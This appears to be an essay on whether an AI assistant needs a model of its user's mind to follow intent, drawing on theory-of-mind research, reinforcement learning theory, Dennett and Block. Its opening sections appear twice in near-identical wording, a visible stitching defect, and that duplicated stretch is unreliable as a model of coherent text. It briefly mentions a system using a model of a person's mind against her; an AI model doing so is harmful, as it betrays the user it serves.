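# Whether following a speaker's intent requires modeling the speaker's mind or only reliable behavior

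## The question, its terms and the two answers

Whether an AI system needs a model of its user's mind to do what the user wants is an open question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The question comes up because people leave much unsaid when they give instructions and are sometimes wrong about the situation they are talking about.

Suppose that on Monday Maria saves a signed contract in a folder named Drafts. On Tuesday a colleague moves it to a folder named Final and puts an older, unsigned version in Drafts. Maria sees none of this. On Wednesday she tells an assistant with access to the company's files and email to send the client the contract that's in Drafts. Taken literally, her words pick out the unsigned version. She wants the client to have the signed one, and an assistant that did exactly as she said would have let her down. (A careful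 assistant might check with her first, but to see that there is anything to check, it already has to register the gap.)

Two assistants could both get this right in different ways. One tracks what Maria has seen. Nothing suggests that she opened the folder after Monday, so it assumes she thinks the signed contract is still there. The other follows a habit learned in training, without tracking what Maria has seen. When someone wants a contract sent to a client, it sends the latest signed version, wherever that is. On Wednesday, nobody could tell the two apart by their behavior.

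In a variant of the story, the colleague emailed Maria on Tuesday to explain the swap, and the client has since asked to see the earlier wording. Maria uses the same words about the same folders, but this time she means the older version. The assistant that tracks what she knows can tell this, while the one that relies on habit sends the wrong file. Much of the disagreement over whether AI systems need to model minds is about how much such cases should worry us and what it would take to handle them.

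### Principals, intent and theory of mind

Maria is the assistant's *principal*, the person or organization whose instructions a system should follow. A system can have several principals at once. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word for Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude and the users who talk to it.

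*Intent* means what a speaker is trying to bring about by saying something, as distinct from the literal content of the words. The standard description of this gap comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker means. In one of his examples, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has said only where a garage is, but the driver infers that it is probably open and has petrol to sell, since otherwise the remark would be useless. On Grice's account, listeners assume that speakers are cooperating with them, so they fill in whatever makes the remark informative and relevant.

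Researchers disagree about whether this filling-in requires reasoning about the speaker's mind. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe one camp that ties the two abilities closely together and another that treats them as separable. They add that language models could help settle the question, because a model that understood indirect speech well but reasoned badly about other people's beliefs would be evidence against the view that the first ability strictly requires the second.

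*Theory of mind* is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict or explain what they do. Premack and Woodruff coined the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. The usual test is a *false-belief task*, which asks what someone will do or think when that person's belief about the situation is wrong. The best-known version is in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), which adapted a puppet play by Wimmer and Perner to study autistic children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, she will look in the basket because she still believes the marble is there. Leslie (1994) reports that children understand this by about the age of four. Maria's contract is the same puzzle, with folders in place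 of the basket and box.

Sally's belief must be false for the task to test whether a child is tracking it. If Sally knew where the marble was, a child could answer correctly by pointing to where it really is, without thinking about Sally at all. Leslie (2000) observes that a correct prediction also depends on Sally wanting the marble.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, take from earlier work two conditions that a proper test of theory of mind should meet. The mental state must differ from the test-taker's own, and no easier process may account for success. The second condition is hard to verify. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A language model could say that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens. It would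 then be using a *shortcut*, a rule that gives right answers on familiar data by relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. The habit of sending the latest signed contract is also a shortcut.

### Predicting someone and acting on the prediction

Sally's observer only has to answer a question, whereas Maria's assistant has to act. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, named the two abilities involved. *Literal theory of mind* is correctly predicting or stating what another agent thinks or will do. *Functional theory of mind* is choosing one's own actions well, given how the other agent behaves. An assistant that can say that Maria believes the signed contract is in Drafts, but then sends the unsigned one, has the literal ability but not the functional one.

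We assume that people use what they know about each other when they decide what to do, which is why a psychologist can learn about a child's social abilities by asking where a character in a story will look for a marble. Riemer and colleagues argue that we cannot assume this of language models. In simple repeated games, they found open models that predicted a partner accurately and still played badly against that partner. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, relates this difference to a wider "knowing-doing gap". The gap is not a fixed feature of the technology, since Sohail, Zhong and colleagues found in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) that GPT-5 adapted its play to increasingly sophisticated opponents and did better than the human participants.

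Following a principal's intent is a functional matter, so tests of literal theory of mind bear on it only indirectly. But neither the literal nor the functional definition mentions what happens inside the system. Both of Maria's assistants, including the one with the habit, showed functional theory of mind on Wednesday, but whether either really models her is still open.

### Four things "genuine" can mean

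People who ask whether a language model genuinely models minds may be asking for quite different things.

Some people who ask for genuine understanding want behavior that stays right when the situation varies. De Haan and colleagues take this view, and they follow Alan Turing in treating acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. They can still say that a model's understanding isn't real, by which they mean that it passes the standard problem but fails when someone changes a detail that should change the answer. An assistant that sent the right contract in both versions of Maria's story, and in many similar cases, would have genuine understanding in this sense.

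A more demanding reading requires a *mental-state model*, which is something in the system that represents another's beliefs and goals, changes with evidence about them and helps produce the system's behavior. In the contract case, the system would need an internal state that represents Maria's belief that the signed version is in Drafts. That state would have to change when the colleague's email reaches her, and the change would have to affect which file the system sends. A state that tracked her belief accurately but was not used by anything else in the system would not qualify.

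In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) treat a theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce action, which requires more than a variable. The model should be coherent, combining costs, desires and beliefs systematically to predict what someone will do. It should be abstract, so that the same principles apply to fruit in baskets and to films at a festival. It should also be consistent in both directions, so that a desire inferred from an action can be used to predict that action. An assistant could track Maria's beliefs about files very well and fail all three requirements, because its tracking might work only for folders. Muchovej and colleagues don't require the theory to resemble ours, and they note that children and adults already have different ones, as do humans and other primates.

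The remaining meaning is humanlike or conscious understanding, in which the system goes through the process a person would, or consciously experiences grasping what Maria wants. The dispute about alignment doesn't depend on either. An assistant that tracked Maria's beliefs in a way nothing like a human's would serve her just as well as a humanlike one if it tracked them equally well. A conscious assistant would still send the wrong file if it misread her. De Haan and colleagues set questions of consciousness aside as beyond their scope, and one can do the same here without taking a position on whether AI systems are or could be conscious.

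Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, object to treating cognitive abilities as all or nothing, so that a model that fails one task humans can do is taken to lack the ability altogether. Their objection applies to the other three meanings. Robustness comes in degrees, and I think the same is true of how closely an internal variable follows someone's beliefs and how far a causal theory carries over from one domain to another.

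## The question, its terms and the two answers

Whether an AI system needs to model its user's mind to do what the user wants is an open question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The question arises because people leave much unsaid when they give instructions and are sometimes wrong about the situation they are talking about.

Suppose that on Monday Maria saves a signed contract in a folder named Drafts. On Tuesday a colleague moves it to a folder named Final and puts an older, unsigned version in Drafts. Maria sees none of this. On Wednesday she tells an assistant with access to the company's files and email to send the client the contract that's in Drafts. Her literal words pick out the unsigned version. She wants the client to have the signed one, and an assistant that did exactly as she said would have let her down. (A careful assistant might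 check with her first, but to see that there is anything to check, it already has to register the gap.)

Two assistants could both get this right by different methods while behaving identically on Wednesday. One keeps track of what Maria has seen. Nothing suggests that she opened the folder after Monday, so it assumes she thinks the signed contract is still there. The other doesn't track what she has seen. It learned in training to send the latest signed version, wherever that is, when someone asks for a contract to go to a client.

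In a second version of the story, the colleague emailed Maria on Tuesday to explain the swap, and the client has since asked to see the earlier wording. Maria uses the same words about the same folders, but now she means the older version. The assistant that tracks what she knows can work out which file she wants, but the one that acts from habit sends the wrong one. Much of the disagreement over whether AI systems need to model minds is about how much cases like this matter and what it would take to handle them.

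### Principals, intent and theory of mind

Maria is the assistant's *principal*, the person or organization whose instructions a system should follow. A system can have several principals at once. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, applies the word to Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude and the users who talk to it.

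*Intent* means what a speaker is trying to bring about by saying something, as distinct from the literal content of the words. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard description of this difference, separating what a speaker says from what the speaker means. In one of his examples, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has said only where a garage is, but the driver infers that it is probably open and has petrol to sell, since otherwise the remark would be useless. On Grice's account, listeners assume that speakers are cooperating and fill in whatever makes the remark informative and relevant.

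Researchers disagree about whether this filling-in requires reasoning about the speaker's mind. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, the cognitive scientists Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe one camp that closely links the two abilities and another that treats them as separable. They add that language models could help settle the disagreement, because a model that understood indirect speech well but reasoned poorly about other people's beliefs would be evidence that the first ability doesn't strictly require the second.

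*Theory of mind* is what psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict or explain what they do. Premack and Woodruff coined the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. The usual test is a *false-belief task*, in which the participant predicts what someone with a mistaken belief about the situation will do or think. The best-known version comes from *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), which adapted a puppet play by Wimmer and Perner to study autistic children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, and Leslie (1994) reports that children understand this by about age four. Maria's contract is the same puzzle,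 with folders in place of the basket and box.

Sally's belief has to be false because, if she knew where the marble was, a child could answer correctly by pointing to its real location without thinking about Sally. Leslie (2000) observes that a correct prediction also depends on Sally wanting the marble.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, take two conditions for a proper test of theory of mind from earlier work. The mental state has to differ from the test-taker's own, and no easier process may account for success. The second condition is hard to verify. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A language model could say that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. That would be a *shortcut*, as is the habit of sending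 the latest signed contract. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on familiar data by relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer.

### Predicting someone and acting on the prediction

A child watching Sally only has to answer a question, but Maria's assistant has to act. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the abilities these tasks require. *Literal theory of mind* is correctly predicting or stating what another agent thinks or will do. *Functional theory of mind* is choosing one's own actions well, given how the other agent behaves. An assistant has the literal ability but lacks the functional one if it can report that Maria believes the signed contract is in Drafts and then sends the unsigned one.

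People normally use what they know about each other when they decide what to do, so a psychologist can learn something about a child's social abilities by asking where a character will look for a marble. Riemer and colleagues argue that this can't be assumed of language models. In simple repeated games, they found open models that predicted a partner accurately and still played badly against that partner. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, relates this difference to a wider "knowing-doing gap". Not all language models show this gap. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 adapted its play to opponents of increasing sophistication and did better than the human participants.

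Following a principal's intent is a functional matter, so tests of literal theory of mind bear on it only indirectly. But neither definition mentions what goes on inside the system. Both of Maria's assistants chose well on Wednesday, including the one with the habit, so their choices don't show whether either of them actually models her.

### Four things "genuine" can mean

People who ask whether a language model genuinely models minds may be asking for quite different things.

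Some people use "genuine understanding" to mean behavior that stays right when the situation varies. De Haan and colleagues take this view, and follow Alan Turing in treating acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. They can still make sense of the complaint that a model's understanding isn't real, because they think the lack shows in its responses, as when it solves a standard problem but fails after someone makes a seemingly trivial change to it. An assistant would genuinely understand in this sense if it sent the right contract in both versions of Maria's story and in many others like them.

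A more demanding reading requires a *mental-state model*, an internal state that represents another's beliefs and goals, changes with evidence about them and helps produce the system's behavior. In the contract case, some internal state would have to represent Maria's belief that the signed version is in Drafts. It would have to change when the colleague's email reaches her, and that change would have to affect which file the system sends. A state that tracked her belief accurately but that the rest of the system didn't use would not qualify.

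In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) look for a causal model of how mental states produce action, not just a variable. The model should have three properties. It should be coherent, meaning that it systematically combines costs, desires and beliefs to predict what someone will do. It should be abstract, so that the same principles apply to fruit in baskets and to films at a festival. And it should be consistent in both directions, meaning that if the system infers a desire from an action, feeding that desire back in should predict the action. An assistant could track Maria's beliefs about files very well and still lack all three properties, because its tracking might work only for folders. Muchovej and colleagues don't require the theory to resemble the adult human one. They note that children and adults have different theories, as do humans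 and other primates.

The remaining meaning is humanlike or conscious understanding, in which the system goes through the process a person would go through, or there is something it is like for it to grasp what Maria wants. The dispute about alignment doesn't need this meaning. An assistant that tracked Maria's beliefs well would serve her as well as a humanlike one, even if its method were alien, and a conscious assistant that misread her would still send the wrong file. De Haan and colleagues set questions of consciousness aside as beyond their scope, and this report can do the same without taking a position on whether AI systems are or could be conscious.

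Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, object to treating cognitive abilities as all or nothing. On that view, a model that fails a single task on which humans succeed lacks the ability altogether. Their objection applies to most senses of "genuine". Robustness clearly comes in degrees. Presumably, an internal variable can also follow someone's beliefs more or less closely, and a causal theory can carry over more or less fully from one domain to another.

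### Matching the answer or matching the computation

Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement over theory of mind in language models to an ambiguity about what a model has to match. Suppose a person observes an action *A* and infers a mental state *M* from it through some computation *f*. A language model given the same *A* arrives at some *M′* through some *f′*. One can ask whether *M* = *M′*, meaning that the model gives the answers people give, or whether *f* = *f′*, meaning that it reaches them in the same way. Hu and colleagues compare this to multiplication. A lookup table can supply correct products, which is enough for someone who only wants the products, but someone who wants to know whether the system has learned to multiply also has to ask how it produces them.

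On this reading, the favorable and unfavorable findings about language models can both be right. Most of the favorable ones show models giving humanlike answers, while most of the unfavorable ones come from altered problems and are offered as evidence that the models reach those answers by some other means.

Hu and colleagues favor the computational view, because theory of mind supports too many kinds of behavior for anyone to test each one, just as no one could list every multiplication problem. They also worry about "training away", in which a developer updates a model on the problems it failed and raises its score without changing its computation, like adding entries to a lookup table. Yet they allow an exception based on behavior. Where a product could cause emotional or physical harm, they accept that a developer may want it to handle situations of any complexity, even though such a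 strict test no longer isolates theory of mind.

Their diagnosis needs one adjustment for alignment, because they are interested in human cognition as well as machines and so compare models with people. Maria's assistant should be judged by what she wanted, not by whether its answers or methods match a person's, since a tired human assistant might well have sent the unsigned contract. The question about computation is then whether the assistant has any process, humanlike or not, that tracks her beliefs and goals.

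### The behavior view and the model view

One answer, the *behavior view*, is that reliable recovery of intent is all that matters, whatever produces it. Riemer and colleagues put the case for it most clearly, though their subject is testing and they don't discuss the matter as one of alignment. A description of a capability, they argue, should concern the problem it solves and leave the method open. A system might predict another agent by relying on a variable that is perfectly correlated with whatever the agent is actually considering. In that case, they think, it is of no practical consequence that the system has no explicit model of the agent's mind. They add a point from reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from reward: methods that build an explicit model of their environment and methods that don't can express the same behaviors. So no behavior is out of reach without a model.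 (That is a claim about what is possible. Which solution a given course of training will actually find is a separate matter.)

Someone who holds the behavior view can demand more than a high test score before trusting the assistant with contracts. They can insist on testing it with Maria informed, uninformed and misinformed. But they deny that alignment also depends on the mechanism once the behavior is reliable. They would expect reliability *off-distribution*, meaning in conditions that differ from those of a system's training and testing, to depend on how broad the training and testing were. In their view, an assistant that has handled enough cases where users' beliefs differ from the facts should handle new ones, whatever is going on inside it. They would give no special credit for a mental-state model, since a model of Maria's mind can be wrong too.

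According to the *model view*, a system recovers intent reliably under new conditions only if it does so with a mental-state model. The main reason, which Muchovej and colleagues give in their closing discussion, is that a system with a theory of mind should make reasonable judgments even far outside its training data, so one could have more confidence in it across widely varying situations. The contract assistant illustrates this. A designer could patch its habit with a further rule that if Maria has opened the folder or received an email about it since the swap, the assistant should take her at her word. That handles both versions of the story, but if she mentions that her colleague explained the swap over lunch, the patched rule doesn't cover the case. What the rule checks was perfectly correlated with her belief only while folders and emails were the only ways she learned things. The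 designer can go on patching, but a rule that took account of every way Maria might learn something would be hard to tell apart from a mental-state model as defined above.

On the model view, therefore, two systems that score equally on familiar cases should behave differently when the usual correlations break. The one without a mental-state model should err in the direction of its shortcut, sending signed contracts to clients who asked for something else. An assistant that adjusts correctly to the email should also adjust to the lunch, because both change the same internal state. But "only if" makes a mental-state model necessary, not sufficient. Someone who holds the model view can still expect many failures from systems that have such models, because a system can represent accurately what Maria believes and wants but fail to act on it, or use it against her.

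## Conceptual arguments: does it matter what produces the right behavior?

On both views, Maria's assistant should send her client the right file. The views differ on whether it matters how the assistant does this, as long as it does so reliably. Philosophers were debating this question long before language models existed, but usually about intelligence or belief rather than following instructions, so some of their arguments apply to Maria's assistant better than others.

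### Defining an ability by the problem it solves

Riemer and colleagues carry their view that a capability is a matter of the problem solved, not the method, into a formula for functional theory of mind. Suppose an agent plays *T* rounds with a partner. Let *r*ₜ be the reward it gets in round *t*, and *b*ₜ the reward it would have got by responding to that partner in the best possible way. Its *regret* is the total shortfall:

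regret = (*b*₁ − *r*₁) + (*b*₂ − *r*₂) + … + (*b*_T − *r*_T)

An agent with lower regret has a better functional theory of mind. The formula uses only rewards, so two agents that earn the same rewards get the same score, regardless of how they work internally. If Maria's assistant earns 1 for the right file and 0 for a wrong one, its regret is the number of wrong files.

One could object that having a theory of mind means having a theory, so a definition that doesn't require one describes something else. Riemer and colleagues answer with their point from reinforcement learning that no behavior requires a model. A *model-based* system learns how its surroundings respond to its actions and uses this to plan, while a *model-free* system learns directly which actions lead to reward. The two are equally expressive in the sense that a model-free system could in principle have the same *policy*,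 or rule for picking actions, as any model-based system.

There is also a positive argument for doing without a separate model of the speaker's mind. Riemer and colleagues cite research showing that systems that learn to predict and decide together often outperform those that first make the best prediction they can and then act on it, because some prediction errors hardly affect the decision and others ruin it. For example, an assistant could model Maria's beliefs in detail, get nearly all of them right, and still be wrong about the folder.

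De Haan and colleagues also make no distinction between a skill and the appearance of one, but for a different reason, because they want to avoid questions about consciousness. But a model of a speaker's mental states has nothing to do with experience. Whether the assistant has such a model is a factual question about its computation, which we can ask without addressing consciousness.

### What a system can express and what it can learn

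Equal expressiveness is a weaker premise than it looks, because it concerns systems with no limit on size or training. Real assistants have limited size and training data, and theorists have shown that either limit can favor learning a model.

Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, compare how complex a circuit must be to represent the different things a system might learn. For a broad class of problems, the environment's rules take a simpler circuit than the value function, which gives the future reward to expect from each action in each situation. Chess illustrates this loosely, since its rules fit on a page but nobody could write down the value of every position. A follow-up, *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), points out that this gap may be too small to matter,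 since a neural network with a fixed number of layers can represent functions on both sides of it, and then establishes a larger gap.

*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (2018) gives a similar result about data. For some problems, the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the length of the task for every model-free method in a broad class, but only polynomially for a model-based method. Some of these problems have a state made up of many separate variables, each of which depends on only a few others.

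What Maria knows is arguably like this. She may or may not have opened the folder, read the email or talked to her colleague at lunch, and thirty such yes-or-no facts can combine in about a billion ways. An assistant that had to learn a separate response to each combination would never see most of them in training. An assistant that recorded each fact and worked out her belief from the record wouldn't need to have seen them.

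These theorems don't settle the question. The result about data assumes that the true model is among the candidates the system starts with, and nobody has a set of candidate models of people that is sure to include the true one. Model-based methods also don't always use data more efficiently than model-free ones. In the setting of *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Parameterized MDPs with a Generative Model* (2021), a model-based method uses data as efficiently as any method can. The most common model-free method doesn't, but some of its variants do. The same paper adds that estimating a model in advance may be unrealistic in many applications. And a model of the environment need not be a model of a mind, since a planner could predict which files Maria will complain about without representing anything she believes.

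So the expressiveness argument leaves open whether an assistant with a practical size and amount of training can follow intent reliably without modeling the speaker's mind. The learnability results give some support to the view that it can't, but only by analogy.

Riemer and colleagues' other premise, the perfectly correlated variable, is ambiguous. If the correlation holds only in the data so far, the variable may be a shortcut. If it holds in every possible situation, the variable is as hard to distinguish from a mental-state model as the fully patched rule for Maria's files is. Neither reading gives a clear case of a system that lacks such a model and works just as well without one.

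The essay *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* proposes a standard for inferring hidden quantities that applies here. The inferred value should support good predictions in a wide variety of situations, including ones where somebody intervenes on the supposed cause. Margarine consumption, for example, may predict the divorce rate well without causing it, in which case the predictions would fail if somebody changed how much margarine people ate. This problem differs from ordinary overfitting, where a system memorizes quirks of its training examples. Testing on new examples from the same source would expose overfitting, but it would not expose the margarine error, because the correlation would still hold in those examples.

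### Dennett on what believing amounts to

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, ties mental states to behavior even more closely. He describes a strategy, the *intentional stance*, in which one treats a thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. For Dennett, being a believer is nothing more than being a system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions.

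Dennett answers the objection that his standard for having beliefs is too broad by excluding cases where attributing beliefs adds no predictive power. For example, we could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by assuming that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, but we could already predict that without the assumption.

The same test separates Maria's two assistants. On Wednesday, it adds nothing to suppose that the habitual assistant has beliefs about what Maria believes, because "it sends the latest signed version" predicts its behavior just as well. In the second version of the story, the supposition predicts wrongly. So someone who follows Dennett can say that one assistant has beliefs about Maria's beliefs and the other doesn't, without looking inside either, as long as there are enough varied cases to observe. (The intentional stance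 also happens to describe what the tracking assistant does with Maria. Dennett's rule of thumb is to credit people with the relevant truths that their experience has made available to them, and Maria's experience stopped short of the swap.)

The essay also contains an argument that helps the other side, although the rest of it seems to support the behavior view. A thermostat has states that one might jokingly call beliefs about the temperature, but if it were attached to a water tank, the same states would be about the water level. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that notices people shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition makes the device more complicated inside and leaves fewer other jobs it could do. By the time its behavior is versatile enough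 for us to seriously call it a believer, its organization contains, at least implicitly, a representation of its surroundings. Dennett concludes that his apparently shallow criterion puts a "severe constraint" on what a believer is like inside.

If that is right, an assistant that kept up with Maria through folders, emails, lunches and everything else would have to be organized in a way that reflects how people come to know things, and so would have something like a model of mental states. But this argument rests on a thought experiment, and a representation that is only implicit in the organization of a whole system may be hard to identify with any particular state.

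### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no amount of correct behavior is enough for intelligence. He gave his opponents a generous definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those nobody will ever make.

Block then describes a machine that has the capacity but, he thinks, no intelligence. A person can type only finitely many sequences of sentences in an hour, so a very large team could in principle list every hour-long conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The machine stores this list. When someone types a sentence A, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints the next sentence, and so on.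 Block compares the machine's intelligence to a toaster's and credits any cleverness it shows to the people who wrote the list.

A list of every sensible hour-long conversation could never exist. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences to the hour. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That reply is fair against such a claim, but disagreements about alignment concern systems that someone could build.

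Even as a thought experiment, Block's machine poses a problem for the model view. If it were extended to handle files and folders, it would send the right contract in every version of Maria's story, because somebody had worked out the answer in advance. It would recover intent reliably without a mental-state model, which is impossible according to the model view. The model view can avoid this counterexample only if it is limited to systems of feasible size. Block also doesn't say what an intelligent system needs inside. He allows that Martians could process information quite differently from us and still be intelligent, and he admits that he can't spell out the "richness" that his machine lacks.

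The exchange about the machine's size is more useful for alignment than the machine itself. Dennett suggested to Block an amended definition that requires a system to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that this concedes his point, since it puts a condition on how the system produces its replies. Physical limits put a similar condition on every real assistant, because none can store an answer for each situation. Each has to rely on some regularity, and what it does in new situations depends on which one. An assistant might rely on "Clients get the latest signed version" or on "People act on what they have had a chance to find out," which covers many more cases.

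Block also describes a smaller machine, which is closer to a practical worry. People in long conversations misread things, get bored and ramble. A machine that only has to do as well as they do might manage with a modest number of stored conversations and some tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences around. That machine could pass a test of limited length without the general capacity the testers were looking for. Block also concedes that a list compiled last year would contain nothing about this year's news, but replies that one can be intelligent without following the news. That reply doesn't help Maria's assistant, which has to handle new information.

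### When the user's behavior is the wrong target

So far "behavior" has meant what the assistant does, but many systems also learn from what their users do, which raises a separate problem. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes a hypothetical "smart" pantry that learns what you eat and restocks itself. You never run out of milk, but you used to keep only small bags of Doritos in the house because you know you overeat when a large one is in front of you. The pantry learns only that you eat them, and orders larger and larger bags. It predicts your behavior very well, and you end up eating far more Doritos than you want to.

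Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an *inversion problem*. The goal involves a mental state that the data don't record, so the system has to infer that state from the behavior it produced. They compare the task to sonar, where the data are the times that sound takes to return to a submarine. The crew needs the physics of sound in water to convert these times into distances, and more measurements can't replace the physics. Similarly, more data about clicks or snacks may improve predictions of clicks and snacking without making it any clearer what people want.

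An audit of Facebook provides a real example. For white users in the United States, the news feed algorithm ranked posts by Black friends systematically lower, and vice versa. In India, it did the same to posts by Muslim friends of Hindu users. Yet when the researchers asked users which posts they would like to see, the users seemed to value both groups' posts equally. The suggested explanation is that people scroll through a feed more or less automatically, and the algorithm learns their automatic preferences. Facebook's algorithm for suggesting new friends, where users choose more deliberately, didn't show the pattern.

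This is a strong argument against systems that aim to predict what users do. It is less clear that it works against the behavior view, which judges a system by whether it recovers intent. Someone who holds that view can say that the pantry fails this standard. But the argument does show that a developer can't check whether a system meets the standard by using only the behavioral record the system learned from. Someone also has to supply knowledge of how wants turn into actions.

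However, that somebody could be the developer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give search engines as one success story. Eye-tracking studies measured how much more people click on a result because it is near the top of the page, and engineers improved their ranking algorithms by correcting for this habit. Such a correction is hardly a model of the searcher's mind.

Such a correction can go wrong when people's habits change, and the paper discusses a directly relevant case. Suppose a platform records some fairly automatic actions, such as clicks, and some more deliberate ones, such as comments. It can then learn how bias declines as choices become more deliberate, but only over the range its data cover. To say what people would choose if they deliberated more than that, the platform has to assume that the curve flattens or steepens beyond the range, and that assumption has to come from a psychological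 model. Kleinberg and Mullainathan knew of no formal technique for combining such models with machine learning, but they didn't think the inference had to be perfect to be useful. Even a pantry that only considered several explanations for the Doritos would help its owner.

Researchers have since proposed systems that do this. Gena (2026), in *Mind Modeling*, describes one that maintains explicit hypotheses about a user's beliefs, goals and emotions and revises them as evidence comes in. Write *m*ₜ for the hypotheses at time *t*, *E*ₜ for the new evidence, *s*ₜ for the system's own state and *c*ₜ for the context. An update rule *U* and a policy π then give:

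*m*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*m*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

*a*ₜ = π(*m*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *c*ₜ)

where *a*ₜ is the system's action. In Gena's example, a robot helps an elderly person with a daily medication routine. At a check-in the person hesitates and doesn't mention the medicine. The robot considers that they may believe they have already taken it, may have forgotten or be unsure, or may be avoiding the subject, and it asks a tentative question that will help it tell which. This would be a mental-state model by design, since the hypotheses respond to evidence and determine what the robot does. But the paper reports no experiment, and it warns that such systems may read too much into people and be too sure of what they infer.

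Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, cite the inversion problem as a motivation for their system, which infers users' motives. A language model groups observations of what someone does on a computer, infers motives from the groups, and then repeats the process on those inferences. On a scale from −3 to 3, the system's conclusions about users scored 1.17 for depth, against −0.37 for an existing method, but 1.30 for accuracy, against 1.72. Zhao and colleagues don't regard the lower accuracy as a sacrifice. In a trial with 12 people, an agent that used the inferred motives proposed actions that were significantly better at addressing the participants' underlying needs and just as useful in the moment. This is evidence that explicit hypotheses about users can help. A trial on people's ordinary computer use can't establish the model view, which is the much stronger claim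 that nothing else will work when conditions change.

### From a theory of mind to confidence in new cases

Muchovej and colleagues come closest to arguing for the model view directly, with their point that a theory of mind would justify more confidence in a system far outside its training data. (GPT-4o, the 2024 model they tested, did not carry its predictions over reliably from fruit to films.)

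Even if a theory of mind makes a system reliable under new conditions, that doesn't show that following a speaker's intent requires one, because something else might make the system reliable too. Muchovej and colleagues even allow that future models may keep gaining social skill without ever having a theory of mind.

Having a theory of mind also doesn't guarantee that an assistant will understand people correctly, because a theory can meet Muchovej and colleagues' requirement of consistency and still be wrong. An assistant that assumed people always know where their files are could apply that principle to every folder and every user, but it would misread Maria every time.

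Suppose an assistant has handled *n* test cases without a mistake, and the cases are a random sample of those it will handle in use. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of making no mistakes in the test would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. So 3,000 cases without a mistake are good evidence that it errs less than about once in a thousand. But the calculation holds only while new cases come from the same source as the old ones. It gives no bound for cases of a new kind, on which two assistants with the same test record may behave quite differently.

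Knowing how an assistant works can help with this. If we knew that its choice of file depends on a state that tracks Maria's belief, we would have a reason to expect it to cope with the conversation over lunch, even if nobody had tested it on a case like that. But our knowledge of the mechanism would also rest on a finite number of experiments, so it wouldn't be certain either. Someone who holds the behavior view can accept all of this, treating the mechanism as evidence about future behavior while denying that it matters for any other reason.

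### Reliable under every relevant change

The two sides could agree that "reliable" should mean reliable under every relevant change in what Maria knows and wants. Riemer and colleagues devised a measure to find out which games are good tests of theory of mind, and it can also help identify which changes are relevant. It takes the best response to one partner, uses it against another, and averages the regret per round over many such pairs, where regret is the number of points by which the response falls short of the best one. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, with partners who each repeat a single move, the average is 1.0 if a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss -1. The response wins against a third of the partners, draws with a third, which is one point short of the best result, and loses to a third, which is two points short. By the same reasoning, a change in Maria's situation is relevant if the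 response that was best before it does badly afterwards. The colleague's email, combined with the client's request for the earlier wording, is a relevant change, but Maria's move to another desk is not.

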